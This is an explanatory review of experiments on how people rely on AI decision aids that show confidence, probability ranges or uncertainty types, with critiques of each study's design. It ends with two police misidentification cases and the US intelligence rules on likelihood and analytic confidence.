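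In the first experiment, 445 people got no aid, the aid's answer alone, or the answer with its probability. The answer alone raised accuracy a lot, and adding the probability raised it a little further (p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Participants' own confidence also tracked their accuracy best when they saw the probability.

The second experiment, with 600 people, added a distribution of probabilities. Half of the participants saw the distribution, drawn either as a needle display with a range or as a plot of dots, and half saw a single probability. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that the distribution would help, but it made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.60), and people's confidence in their own answers was no better calibrated.

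The software produced the distribution by making 100 copies of each case with small random changes to the inputs and running them all through the same random forest. The range therefore shows how sensitive one model is to small changes in a case. Marusich and colleagues had also tried combining three different types of model but dropped the combination because it scored worse, so no participant saw how much different models disagreed.

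They call their uncertainty estimates well calibrated, but their check was weak. They used the Brier score to compare the 100 probabilities for each case with the true answer, and found scores below about 0.25 where the aid was right and above that where it was wrong. Almost any two-way classifier would produce this pattern, including a badly overconfident one, because 0.25 is the score for giving the right answer a probability of 0.5. A probability of 0.7 scores 0.09, and a probability of 0.3 scores 0.49. The ranges may have contained little useful information, in which case nobody could have benefited from them.

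Even a perfect range might not have changed anyone's choice. With two answers and equal stakes, the best choice is the answer with a probability above 0.5, and spread doesn't affect it, as in the earlier treat-or-wait decision. Participants couldn't wait, order a test or consult a specialist. People who understood the range and people who ignored it would have given the same answers, so their answers can't show who understood it. Testing that would have required a decision that spread should affect, such as whether to pay for a second opinion.

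Of the 600 participants, 566 were no more accurate than the aid whose answers they saw, so they would have lost no accuracy by always accepting its answers.

### House prices with the cause of the uncertainty

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, asked people to estimate house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the median income in the area. Participants gave a first estimate, saw a price interval from an AI and could then revise. The measure was the weight of advice:

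$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The AI's estimate here is the midpoint of its interval. If someone first estimates $300,000, the midpoint is $400,000, and they revise their estimate to $350,000, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

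In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses, with intervals from ±3% to ±90%. Half were told that the intervals reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric uncertainty), and half that they reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic uncertainty). Everyone took a tutorial, and the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension check twice.

People relied less on wider intervals. If their first estimate was outside the interval, the fitted weight fell from about 0.87 for the narrowest intervals to about 0.57 for the widest with the data label and about 0.42 with the knowledge label. The difference between the labels was not significant (p = 0.08).

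When a person's first estimate was inside the interval, the weight they gave the AI's advice was only about 0.3, regardless of the interval's width. People apparently took the interval as confirmation and saw little reason to change their estimate. Since a wide interval is more likely to contain anyone's first guess, a very uncertain AI can often seem to agree with the person it advises.

The advice in this experiment was simulated, which limits what the experiment can show about errors. Holstein and colleagues moved each midpoint away from the true price by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty. An interval of ±3% was therefore centred 2.25% away from the true price, and an interval of ±90% was centred 67.5% away. Because width predicted error perfectly, participants were always right to trust the narrow intervals. Width never predicted error perfectly in the tests of real networks described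 earlier.

In the second experiment, another 80 people priced 16 homes. Everyone saw an interval for the overall uncertainty. One group also saw data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty rated separately as very low, low, high or very high, and each person in this group saw all 16 combinations once. The separate ratings made no significant difference to the average weight people gave the advice, which was 0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 without (p = 0.315). In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the separate ratings rejected the advice outright more often when either kind of uncertainty was high or very high. After correction for multiple tests, this effect was significant for data uncertainty (p = 0.026) but not quite for knowledge uncertainty (p = 0.053).

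The two ratings had similar effects. When both were very low and the first estimate was outside the interval, the fitted weight was 0.83. The table shows how much the weight changes from 0.83 as one rating rises.

| Rating | Change when data uncertainty rises | Change when knowledge uncertainty rises |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

Holstein and colleagues conclude that people used one general strategy for both kinds of uncertainty, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. At "very high", the 95% interval for the difference in average weight between the two kinds ran from −0.04 to 0.14. The ratings were also relative, because each was based on quartiles for its own kind. A "very high" knowledge uncertainty could be a smaller dollar amount than a "low" data uncertainty, so people who reacted equally to the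 words may have reacted differently to equal dollar amounts.

People treated low uncertainty of both kinds as a reason to go along with the AI. Across all decisions, they gave its advice an average weight of 0.88 when both uncertainty ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. With a first estimate of $300,000 and advice of $400,000, these averages correspond to revised estimates of $388,000 and $318,000. When both ratings were very high, people gave the advice no weight in at least half of the decisions. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether weighting the advice this way improved people's estimates.

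### Whether people discount the right kind

A simple calculation shows how much each kind of uncertainty ought to matter. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate the expected cost of a patient's care. The person's typical error is $s$, the AI's is $e$, and the two errors are independent and average out to zero. The actual cost then varies randomly around the expected cost. To keep the average squared error as small as possible, the person should give the AI's estimate a weight of

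$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

If $s$ is $3,000 and $e$ is $1,000, the weight is 0.9. If the AI has less information about this kind of patient and $e$ rises to $3,000, the weight falls to 0.5. The random variation in actual costs doesn't appear in the formula because it adds the same error to the person's estimate as to the AI's, so even if it tripled, the best weight in the first case would still be 0.9.

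So people should discount a model's advice for epistemic uncertainty, but for aleatoric uncertainty only if they know something the model was not given. For example, the effect of a leaking roof on a house's price is random to a model that sees only floor area and bedrooms, but a buyer who has seen the leak can account for it. Participants in the house-price experiments saw only four facts about each house, so they had no such advantage. By this standard, they were right to discount the advice for epistemic uncertainty but wrong to discount it about as much for aleatoric uncertainty.

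In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found a stronger version of the same mistake. In a two-stage experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. Showing either kind of uncertainty made people rely on the AI's prediction less than when it was shown alone, but uncertainty from randomness reduced reliance more than uncertainty from missing knowledge. The formula recommends the reverse. One possible reason is that people take "random" to mean nobody can predict the cost, which makes the AI's prediction seem worthless, whereas an AI with limited data may still seem to know more than they do.

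The evidence for this preference is mixed. In the first house-price experiment, reliance tended to fall faster for knowledge uncertainty, while the second showed a slight tendency in the same direction as the insurance experiment. Neither difference was significant, so the claim that people discount randomness more depends mainly on the insurance experiment. In all three experiments, the display stated the source of the uncertainty, which an aid showing "± 0.01" does not.

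*Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier account of an experiment with the same task and the same number of people, reports low and high uncertainty separately. High uncertainty of either kind lowered trust, and low uncertainty raised it above the level for a prediction shown alone. The higher trust may not have increased reliance, since the 2026 paper reports that reliance fell for both kinds of uncertainty. But if low spread does reassure people in practice, showing a wrongly low spread could do more harm than showing none.

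### Curves around a predicted rent

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, had 190 people estimate the rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half of the participants came from an online platform and half were mainly students and researchers. As in the house-price study, they gave an estimate, saw the model's prediction and revised. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other four groups also saw a curve of probable rents with the prediction marked at its mean:

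- a narrow bell curve, with a standard deviation of $80
- a wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of $250
- a lopsided curve, also $250
- a curve with two humps and very little probability at the marked prediction, also $250.

McGrath and colleagues drew the curves by hand to have these properties. They measured how far the final estimates were from the model's predictions, not whether the estimates were accurate.

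People who saw any curve ended an average of $49 closer to the model's prediction than people who saw none (p = 0.004). Those who saw the narrow bell curve ended closest, but the differences among the five groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.069). Even the group that saw the two-humped curve ended closer to the prediction than the group that saw no curve.

The participants may have behaved sensibly, even though they appear to have taken any display of uncertainty as reassurance. If a participant's own estimates are typically off by $800, the formula above gives the model a weight of 0.99 with the narrow curve and at least 0.91 with the wide one, so someone who understood the curves perfectly would have reacted to both in nearly the same way. The "high" standard deviation was only 5% to 9% of the rents predicted in the practice examples, whereas the house-price intervals went up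 to ±90%.

Moving towards the middle of two humps isn't necessarily a mistake. McGrath and colleagues told participants that their bonus depended on the average distance between their guesses and the true rent. If the humps are at $2,800 and $3,200, a guess of $3,000 is off by about $200 whichever hump the true rent is near. A guess of $2,800 is nearly right half the time and off by about $400 the other half, so it is also off by about $200 on average.

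Each participant saw the same type of curve throughout, so nobody could notice that one apartment had a wider curve than another. In the house-price experiments the width changed from case to case, which probably made it easier to react to.

One detail of the rent experiment suggests that people trusted a low spread too much. During practice, everyone saw that the model had predicted $4,800 for an apartment that rented for $4,290. That $510 error is more than six times the narrow curve's standard deviation of $80, so it should practically never happen if the curve is accurate. People in the narrow-curve group therefore had good evidence that the curve understated the model's errors, but they still ended up closer to the model's predictions than any other group.

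Expertise may affect how people respond to the curves. Among the 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning, those shown the narrow curve revised their estimates most, while those shown the other curves revised them about as much as those shown no curve. However, only nine of the 52 were in the narrow-curve group. The remaining 138 participants showed no clear pattern.

McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Leffrang and Müller that found the opposite overall effect. People who saw forecasts of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients followed the model less when the display made the uncertainty more prominent. This difference could be explained if people assume some level of error when they see a prediction without its uncertainty. They would then rely on the model more when the display shows less uncertainty than they had assumed, and less when it shows more.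 None of the researchers asked participants what they had assumed.

### What clinicians say they would want

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, most of them from one university-associated hospital system. They asked about a hypothetical AI agent that issues prescriptions and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. The answers are stated preferences, since nobody used such a system or treated a patient as part of the survey.

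Two scenarios described the kinds of uncertainty without naming them. In one, the patient's case was truly ambiguous, and in the other, the AI had seen too few similar patients. Of the participants, 59.8% said the scenarios required fundamentally different approaches and 9.8% saw minor differences, so 69.6% saw some difference. Another 22.7% would have approached both the same way, and 7.6% were unsure. Participants also chose what the screen should show.

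| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | Too few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The scenarios correspond to the two low-confidence rows of the table near the beginning, and the clinicians' answers roughly match the table's usual interpretation. But more than a third still wanted to see options for a kind of patient the AI had little data on. LaRocco and colleagues argue that recommendations are most dangerous in this situation, because people tend to follow them and the AI has no sound basis for making them.

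The clinicians surveyed said they would treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, while people pricing houses treated them much the same. The results don't conflict, because the people and tasks were different. The survey doesn't show whether the clinicians would act on the distinction with a patient waiting.

The clinicians did care about calibration. On a five-point scale comparing safety with that of an agent that never refers cases, they rated an agent that refers cases based on uncalibrated confidence at 2.06 and one that uses calibrated confidence at 3.71. They apparently thought misleading confidence would be worse than no referral mechanism.

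High confidence featured directly only in the questions about blame. The clinicians assigned responsibility from 0 to 5 after a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that the AI had prescribed. If the AI had not referred the case to a clinician, they gave the organisation behind the AI 0.29 points more when the AI had been confident than when it had not. If the AI had referred the case and the clinician had agreed with it, they gave the clinician 0.16 points less when the AI had been confident. The differences are small and the analysis was exploratory, but they suggest an incentive not to question a confident AI, since clinicians may expect less blame for agreeing with it.

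LaRocco and colleagues treat confidence and uncertainty as opposites, as do Cassenti and Kaplan in their proposal for Army aids. A confident answer then has low uncertainty by definition, so researchers cannot ask people about a confident answer with high spread.

### Probability and certainty in words

In *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, the psychologists Løhre and Teigen (2016) studied what people communicate with a spoken version of the pair. "There is a 60% probability" places the uncertainty in the world, and "I am 70% certain" places it in the speaker. The grammatical subject is the main clue to which one the speaker means.

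The sentence in their title is hard to translate into confidence and spread. The speaker could be 70% certain that the probability is close to 60%, which would be second-order uncertainty, but "close" leaves the width of the spread undefined. A listener could also take the 70% as another estimate of the event's probability and settle on something like 65%. This misunderstanding is easy to make because people often use "it is 90% certain" to mean "it is 90% probable". An aid that expresses the second number in words, such as "96% probable, 99% certain", would invite the same misunderstanding.

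People used to ranges could misread the aid's output in a different way. Teigen, in a survey of how people interpret uncertain statements, notes that researchers have usually studied probabilities and ranges separately, though a statement can combine them, as in "0–4 mm of rain is very likely". A forecaster who widens that range to 0–10 mm can be more certain of being right, so a wide range goes with a high probability. In the aid's output, by contrast, high spread lowers confidence. Someone used to ranges could read "0.96 ± 0.01" as a 96% chance of being within 1% of the truth, which is far more than the aid's output means.

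Training might prevent such misreadings. The user tests that Cassenti and Kaplan proposed would cover displays with base rates and could also vary how participants learn to interpret them. Marusich's team showed participants probabilities and ranges without belief masses or base rates, and did not vary the type of training.

The house-price study suggests how much preparation people may need. In its second experiment, participants took a four-part tutorial with a comprehension check after each part, and they could reopen the tutorials at any time. The results come from people who had just passed those checks. An operator who has used an aid for a year without such a tutorial may understand "±" much less well.

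### Confident, low-spread answers that are wrong

None of these studies reports what people did when an aid gave a wrong answer with high confidence and low spread.

| Study | Closest thing to confidence | Closest thing to spread | Confident, low-spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues, second experiment | Probability of the answer | Range of one model's probabilities after small changes to the case | Results not separated by whether the aid was right |
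| Holstein and colleagues, first experiment | None | Width of a price interval | Impossible, because error was proportional to width |
| Holstein and colleagues, second experiment | Rating of data uncertainty | Rating of knowledge uncertainty | Reliance measured, but not whether it was justified |
| Asrzad and colleagues | Uncertainty from randomness | Uncertainty from missing knowledge | Results concern trust and reliance |
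| McGrath and colleagues | None | Width and shape of a curve | Test apartments were hypothetical, with no true rent |
| LaRocco and colleagues | Described in words | Scenario with too few similar patients | Only in questions about blame, and a drug reaction doesn't prove that the prescription was wrong |

The nearest indirect evidence is the weight of 0.88 that people gave to house-price advice with very low uncertainty of both kinds. If they gave the same weight to wrong advice, someone whose first estimate was exactly right would end up $88,000 too high after seeing a midpoint $100,000 too high. They might be more suspicious of advice that looked implausible, but the experiment can't show this.

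Existing data from the experiments by Marusich and colleagues may help. The random forest was wrong on about 18% of the cases, so participants in the second experiment made roughly 4,300 decisions after seeing a wrong answer, about half of them with a range. The data are available, so another researcher could compare wrong answers that had a high probability and a narrow range with equally confident wrong answers shown without a range, though the ranges would still come from a single model.

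A new experiment would have to allow for how rare confident, low-spread errors are. If an aid is properly calibrated, "0.96 ± 0.01" is wrong about once in 25 times, so a participant who sees it 24 times meets about one error. Adding more errors would make the aid miscalibrated. With six errors in 24, it would be right only 75% of the time at a stated 0.96, and participants who got feedback would have good reason to stop trusting it.

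The alternative is to include one error per person and recruit many people. One error in 24 gives an accuracy of 95.8%, which matches the confidence the aid displays. With 600 participants, half shown "0.96" and half shown "0.96 ± 0.01", the experiment could probably detect a difference of about ten percentage points in how many follow the wrong answer.

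## What people do when a confident aid is wrong

Experiments that gave people a single confidence value, or no number, come closer to testing how people handle a confident error. Several of them compare how people acted on right and wrong advice, but they can't show what effect displaying a low spread would have.

### When the person and the aid find the same cases hard

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online participants to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, everyone did 40 more, eight at each of five levels of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants answered first and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, which matched its accuracy well. Hiding the AI's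 answer from half of the participants while they chose made no significant difference.

Participants who saw the AI's confidence chose the AI more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it chose the AI about equally often at every level. Those who saw it were no more accurate in their final answers than those who didn't. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

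Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for the participants and the AI. When the AI was confident, participants usually agreed with it already, so there were few answers to correct. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better than the AI's.

Participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. The best strategy for someone who knew only the AI's confidence was therefore to accept its answer every time, so showing the score could help only by making people switch to its answer more often. Suppose that at high confidence the AI is right on 95 cases in 100 and the person on 85. Always switching would gain ten correct answers. If the score makes people switch in another 20% of their disagreements, they gain only about two, which an experiment with 72 people could easily miss.

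The experiment also contained few confident errors. The 36 people who saw the score made 288 decisions at the highest confidence level, and the AI was probably wrong in about 14 of them.

The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status from it and telling those participants that it was hidden. This made little difference, perhaps because the AI's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without that information.

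Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Information about the AI, such as its overall accuracy, made people accept its answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Their final answers improved because the AI was much more accurate than they were, but they didn't get any better at spotting its errors.

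### High confidence on wrong advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" giving the advice was a script that got ten of the puzzles right, which made confident errors common enough to study.

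The confidence label was helpful in eight puzzles, meaning it showed high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. It was misleading in seven and medium in five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 on puzzles with misleading ones.

Fregosi and colleagues also calculated two ratios. The first covers people who were right at the start and then saw wrong advice, and divides how often they ended up wrong by how often they stayed right. The second covers people who were wrong at the start and then saw right advice, and divides how often they stayed wrong by how often they corrected themselves. A ratio above 1 means that people ended up wrong more often than right.

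| Confidence label | Right at first, wrong advice | Wrong at first, right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Wrong advice did more harm when it was labelled high-confidence than low-confidence, but most people who had started with the right answer still kept it. The larger effect is in the second column, where people mostly rejected right advice labelled low-confidence. An aid that is too cautious can therefore lead people to ignore a lot of good advice.

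The labels may not explain all of these differences. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some wrong answers may have been more tempting than others. That would explain why wrong advice did more harm with a low label than with a medium one. The study also had no group that saw the same advice without a label.

Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" more strictly than usual. Their helpful labels give high confidence to every right answer and low confidence to every wrong one, which would require a perfect way to separate the two. Even an aid that is calibrated in the usual sense makes some errors with high confidence, and their method would count each of those as miscalibrated. The gap between 20 points and 2 therefore comes from comparing a perfect signal with a reversed one, and it doesn't measure what a hospital would gain by recalibrating an aid.

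### Clinicians reading breast scans

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images at each of five stages. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the AI's answer in the second, and also saw its probabilities in the third. The last two stages added the location of the suspected tumour. The AI was right about 80% of the time.

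Rezaeian and colleagues counted a top probability of 90% or more as high confidence and compared these cases with the stage that showed an answer but no probability. They report that high confidence lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 73.8% (p = 0.020), and attribute this to overreliance.

However, the published statistics look wrong. Low confidence has the larger estimated effect, an 8.7-point drop in accuracy, but a p-value of 0.675. For both results to be correct, one estimate would have to be about 32 times as precise as the other, whereas for trust, agreement and time the two are almost equally precise. The numbers would make sense if someone had swapped either the two effects or the two p-values. If the effects were swapped, high confidence lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. If the p-values were swapped, high confidence had no detectable effect.

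The cause would be uncertain in any case, because the stages came in a fixed order and practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers also didn't report the clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and a drop in overall accuracy doesn't show that people followed confident errors.

Low AI confidence had clearer effects on clinicians, who trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. The increase in trust from high confidence was not statistically significant (p = 0.169), despite the claim in the paper's abstract that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

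Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared correct and misleading AI explanations in a randomised trial with 111 medical students (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so a supervisor could not have relied on that confidence to decide which diagnoses to check.

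### Whether calibration changes what people do

If people respond to confidence, correcting a badly calibrated aid should change their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity after reading a rain forecast, and 175 people how likely they would be to approve a loan. Each participant saw 20 predictions from one of five versions of a model and learned the true outcome after each decision.

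Calibration reduced the model's average calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It had no significant effect on how much participants said they trusted the model, or on the correlation between its predictions and their actions.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems. If calibration lowers every 90% to 80% and every 70% to 65%, people can act more cautiously on every case while the correlation hardly changes, because it measures how consistently people followed the model rather than whether they should have.

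Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choices, which holds that people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are. With the paper's formula and settings, people would act on a stated 0.90 as if it were about 0.79, and on a stated 0.96 as if it were about 0.88. A doctor who should treat a patient when the probability is above 0.9 would therefore wait at 0.96. The correction exaggerates the displayed numbers to compensate, and it significantly raised the correlation compared with calibration alone.

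The drawback is that the displayed numbers no longer match the true frequencies. For people to treat a probability as 0.96, the aid would have to show more than 0.99. An operator who took that number literally would expect fewer than one error in 100, but there would be four.

In a fifth version, the outcomes were random and unrelated to the predictions. Participants trusted this version least, and they acted on its predictions significantly less than on those of the version with the correction. People can notice within 20 cases that an aid is useless, at least when they learn each outcome immediately. But a radiologist may wait weeks to learn a diagnosis or never learn it.

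### Why calibrated confidence may not fit the person using it

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that a rational person can be unable to make the best decisions even when the aid's confidence is perfectly calibrated. They assume that such a person never becomes less willing to act when the aid's confidence or their own rises.

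Suppose an aid shows a pneumonia probability of either 0.95 or 0.85, and a doctor who has already looked at the film is either convinced or doubtful that the patient has pneumonia. As before, treating gains 1 if the patient has pneumonia and loses 9 if not.

| Aid shows | Doctor's first opinion | Films | Films with pneumonia | Total value of treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Convinced | 40 | 35 (87.5%) | −10 |
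| 0.95 | Doubtful | 60 | 60 (100%) | 60 |
| 0.85 | Convinced | 60 | 58 (96.7%) | 40 |
| 0.85 | Doubtful | 40 | 27 (67.5%) | −90 |

The aid is perfectly calibrated, because 95 of the 100 films at 0.95 and 85 of the 100 at 0.85 show pneumonia. The doctor's opinion is useful too, since pneumonia is more common when she is convinced (93%) than when she is doubtful (87%). The best policy is to treat only the two middle groups, for a total of 100, but this requires waiting in the first group, where both the doctor and the aid are most confident. A doctor who treats either middle group will also treat the first, so her total is at most 90.

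This could happen if the same kind of shadow misleads both the aid and the doctor. Their agreement would then be a warning sign, much like agreement between networks that share an error.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an aid *aligned* with a person if the true probability never falls when the aid's or the person's confidence rises. They prove that a sensible person with an aligned aid can follow the best policy. They also prove that when alignment is imperfect, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest such fall. In the example, that fall is 12.5 points, from 100% to 87.5%.

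A hospital can realign an aid by calibrating it separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. The aid would ask for her opinion first, then show 0.875 instead of 0.95 if she was convinced, or 1.00 if she was doubtful. Treating above 0.9 would then give the full 100. The hospital would need a record of doctors' first opinions and enough confirmed diagnoses for every combination of the doctor's confidence and the aid's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also lets people learn the best policy more efficiently.

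The 2023 paper supports the theory with data from four tasks in which people used an aid. Decisions tended to be better in the tasks with better alignment, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The same researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025).

In one study, 703 people played a card game. A computer drew one card from a pile of 65, and participants saw 21 cards from the pile before guessing whether the drawn card was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI probability that the card was red and could change their guess. To vary the alignment, the researchers chose which cards people saw. One group saw cards biased towards the AI's probability, one saw cards biased away from it, and one saw an unbiased selection. The largest fall in true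 probability was 20 points in the first group, 10 in the second and 6 in the third.

When people's first guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups switched to the better colour more often than the first group, by at least 15 percentage points. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the biased cards also meant that the AI often made the same mistakes as the first group and couldn't correct them. Suppose a pile has slightly more red cards than black and the AI's probability of red is below 50%. In the first group, the bias makes people see too many black cards, so they guess black and the AI agrees. In the second group, the bias runs the other way, and people see mostly red.

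The researchers' own calculations support this. They calculated how accurate a sensible person could have been in each group and found barely noticeable differences. The limit that the theory describes is therefore too small to explain a 15-point gap. Errors that the person and the AI share, as in the income experiment, seem a better explanation.

A fourth group gives a cleaner test. Its members saw cards chosen in the same way as the first group's, but their AI had been realigned, which reduced the largest fall from 20 points to 12. They chose the better colour 2 points more often than the first group. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The researchers suggest that more complete realignment may help more, but the benefit they measured is small.

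### Answers that come without a number

Chatbots usually show no confidence value, so people have to judge an answer from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Its 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants did not see.

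People overestimated how often the models' answers were right, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants who judged by how well chatbots usually do would have expected higher accuracy.

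In a second experiment, the explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers. Matching the wording can't help with an error that the model makes with high internal confidence, because the explanation would also be worded confidently.

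*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

The researchers chose these questions because the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six correctly. The results therefore show how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how often chatbots give it. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer. In the versions with payment, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining.

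| Experiment | How people got AI advice | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no payment | On request, recorded | 17% | 1% |
| 2, payment | On request, recorded | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no payment | On request, recorded | 32% | 2% |
| 3, payment | On request, recorded | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no payment | Shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
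| 4, payment | Shown automatically | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people gave the right answer 27.5% of the time when they had no AI and 9.2% when they did. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it. The second experiment also asked people to rate their confidence, and the average was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

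Payment made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still lost money by following it. In the third experiment, people with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 8% and got 76% wrong. That is an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's behaviour can't be explained as sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that. Someone who expects an AI to be right on 80% of film questions has good reason to answer instead of declining, even with money at stake. The experiments show that people did not detect the errors, but not that they reasoned badly. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces declining as much.

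IBM Think, IBM's online magazine, noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and did not test whether uncertainty labels would help. A general warning may not be enough. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify shapes with an AI whose advice got worse during the task, and urged them to be sceptical. According to a summary by their research centre, TRR 318, the warning did not improve performance and tended to make it worse. People who distrust all advice equally also reject good advice, as participants in the puzzle experiment did with the low-confidence labels.

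### Two police cases

In October 2025, an AI gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. According to press reports, security staff caught the error on review and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police then handcuffed and searched the student. The reports don't mention a confidence score, so it is unclear whether anyone saw one.

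Angela Lipps, a woman from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link her to a bank fraud there. Press reports say a detective compared her photographs with images of the suspect and thought the face, build and hair matched. Bank records later indicated she had been in Tennessee at the time, and the case was dismissed. The reports give no match score, and it isn't known whether the detective saw one.

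The detective's comparison was a weaker check than it may seem. A facial recognition search returns the faces most similar to the suspect's, so even a wrong match is likely to look like the suspect to a human. Checking where the matched woman was at the time of the fraud would have given evidence that didn't depend on her appearance.

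## Intelligence, climate and weather: fields that already report both numbers

In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried marking each judgment with a percentage for the probability that it was right and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts that Samuel Wilson, a director of the agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. The agency dropped the scheme, but American intelligence reports still give both probability and confidence in words, as do the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Weather forecasters instead check the spread of their forecasts against what happened.

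In intelligence and climate reports, "likelihood" is the probability of an event, and "confidence" is a judgment of how well founded that probability is. The terms are easy to confuse because an aid's confidence of 0.96 is a likelihood in these reports, and their "confidence" is closer to low spread. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser call the reports' kind of confidence *analytic confidence*, a useful name for keeping the two apart.

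### The American rules

US intelligence analysts follow the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. To express likelihood, they must use one of seven terms, each with a percentage range, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. They may base their confidence in a judgment on its logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. The directive doesn't define what separates high confidence from low.

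Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They would have to write "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment, because…" instead of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." ODNI first issued the rule as guidance in 2013. The rule grew out of complaints from senior readers, according to NIU (2024), a paper that the National Intelligence University finished in 2019.

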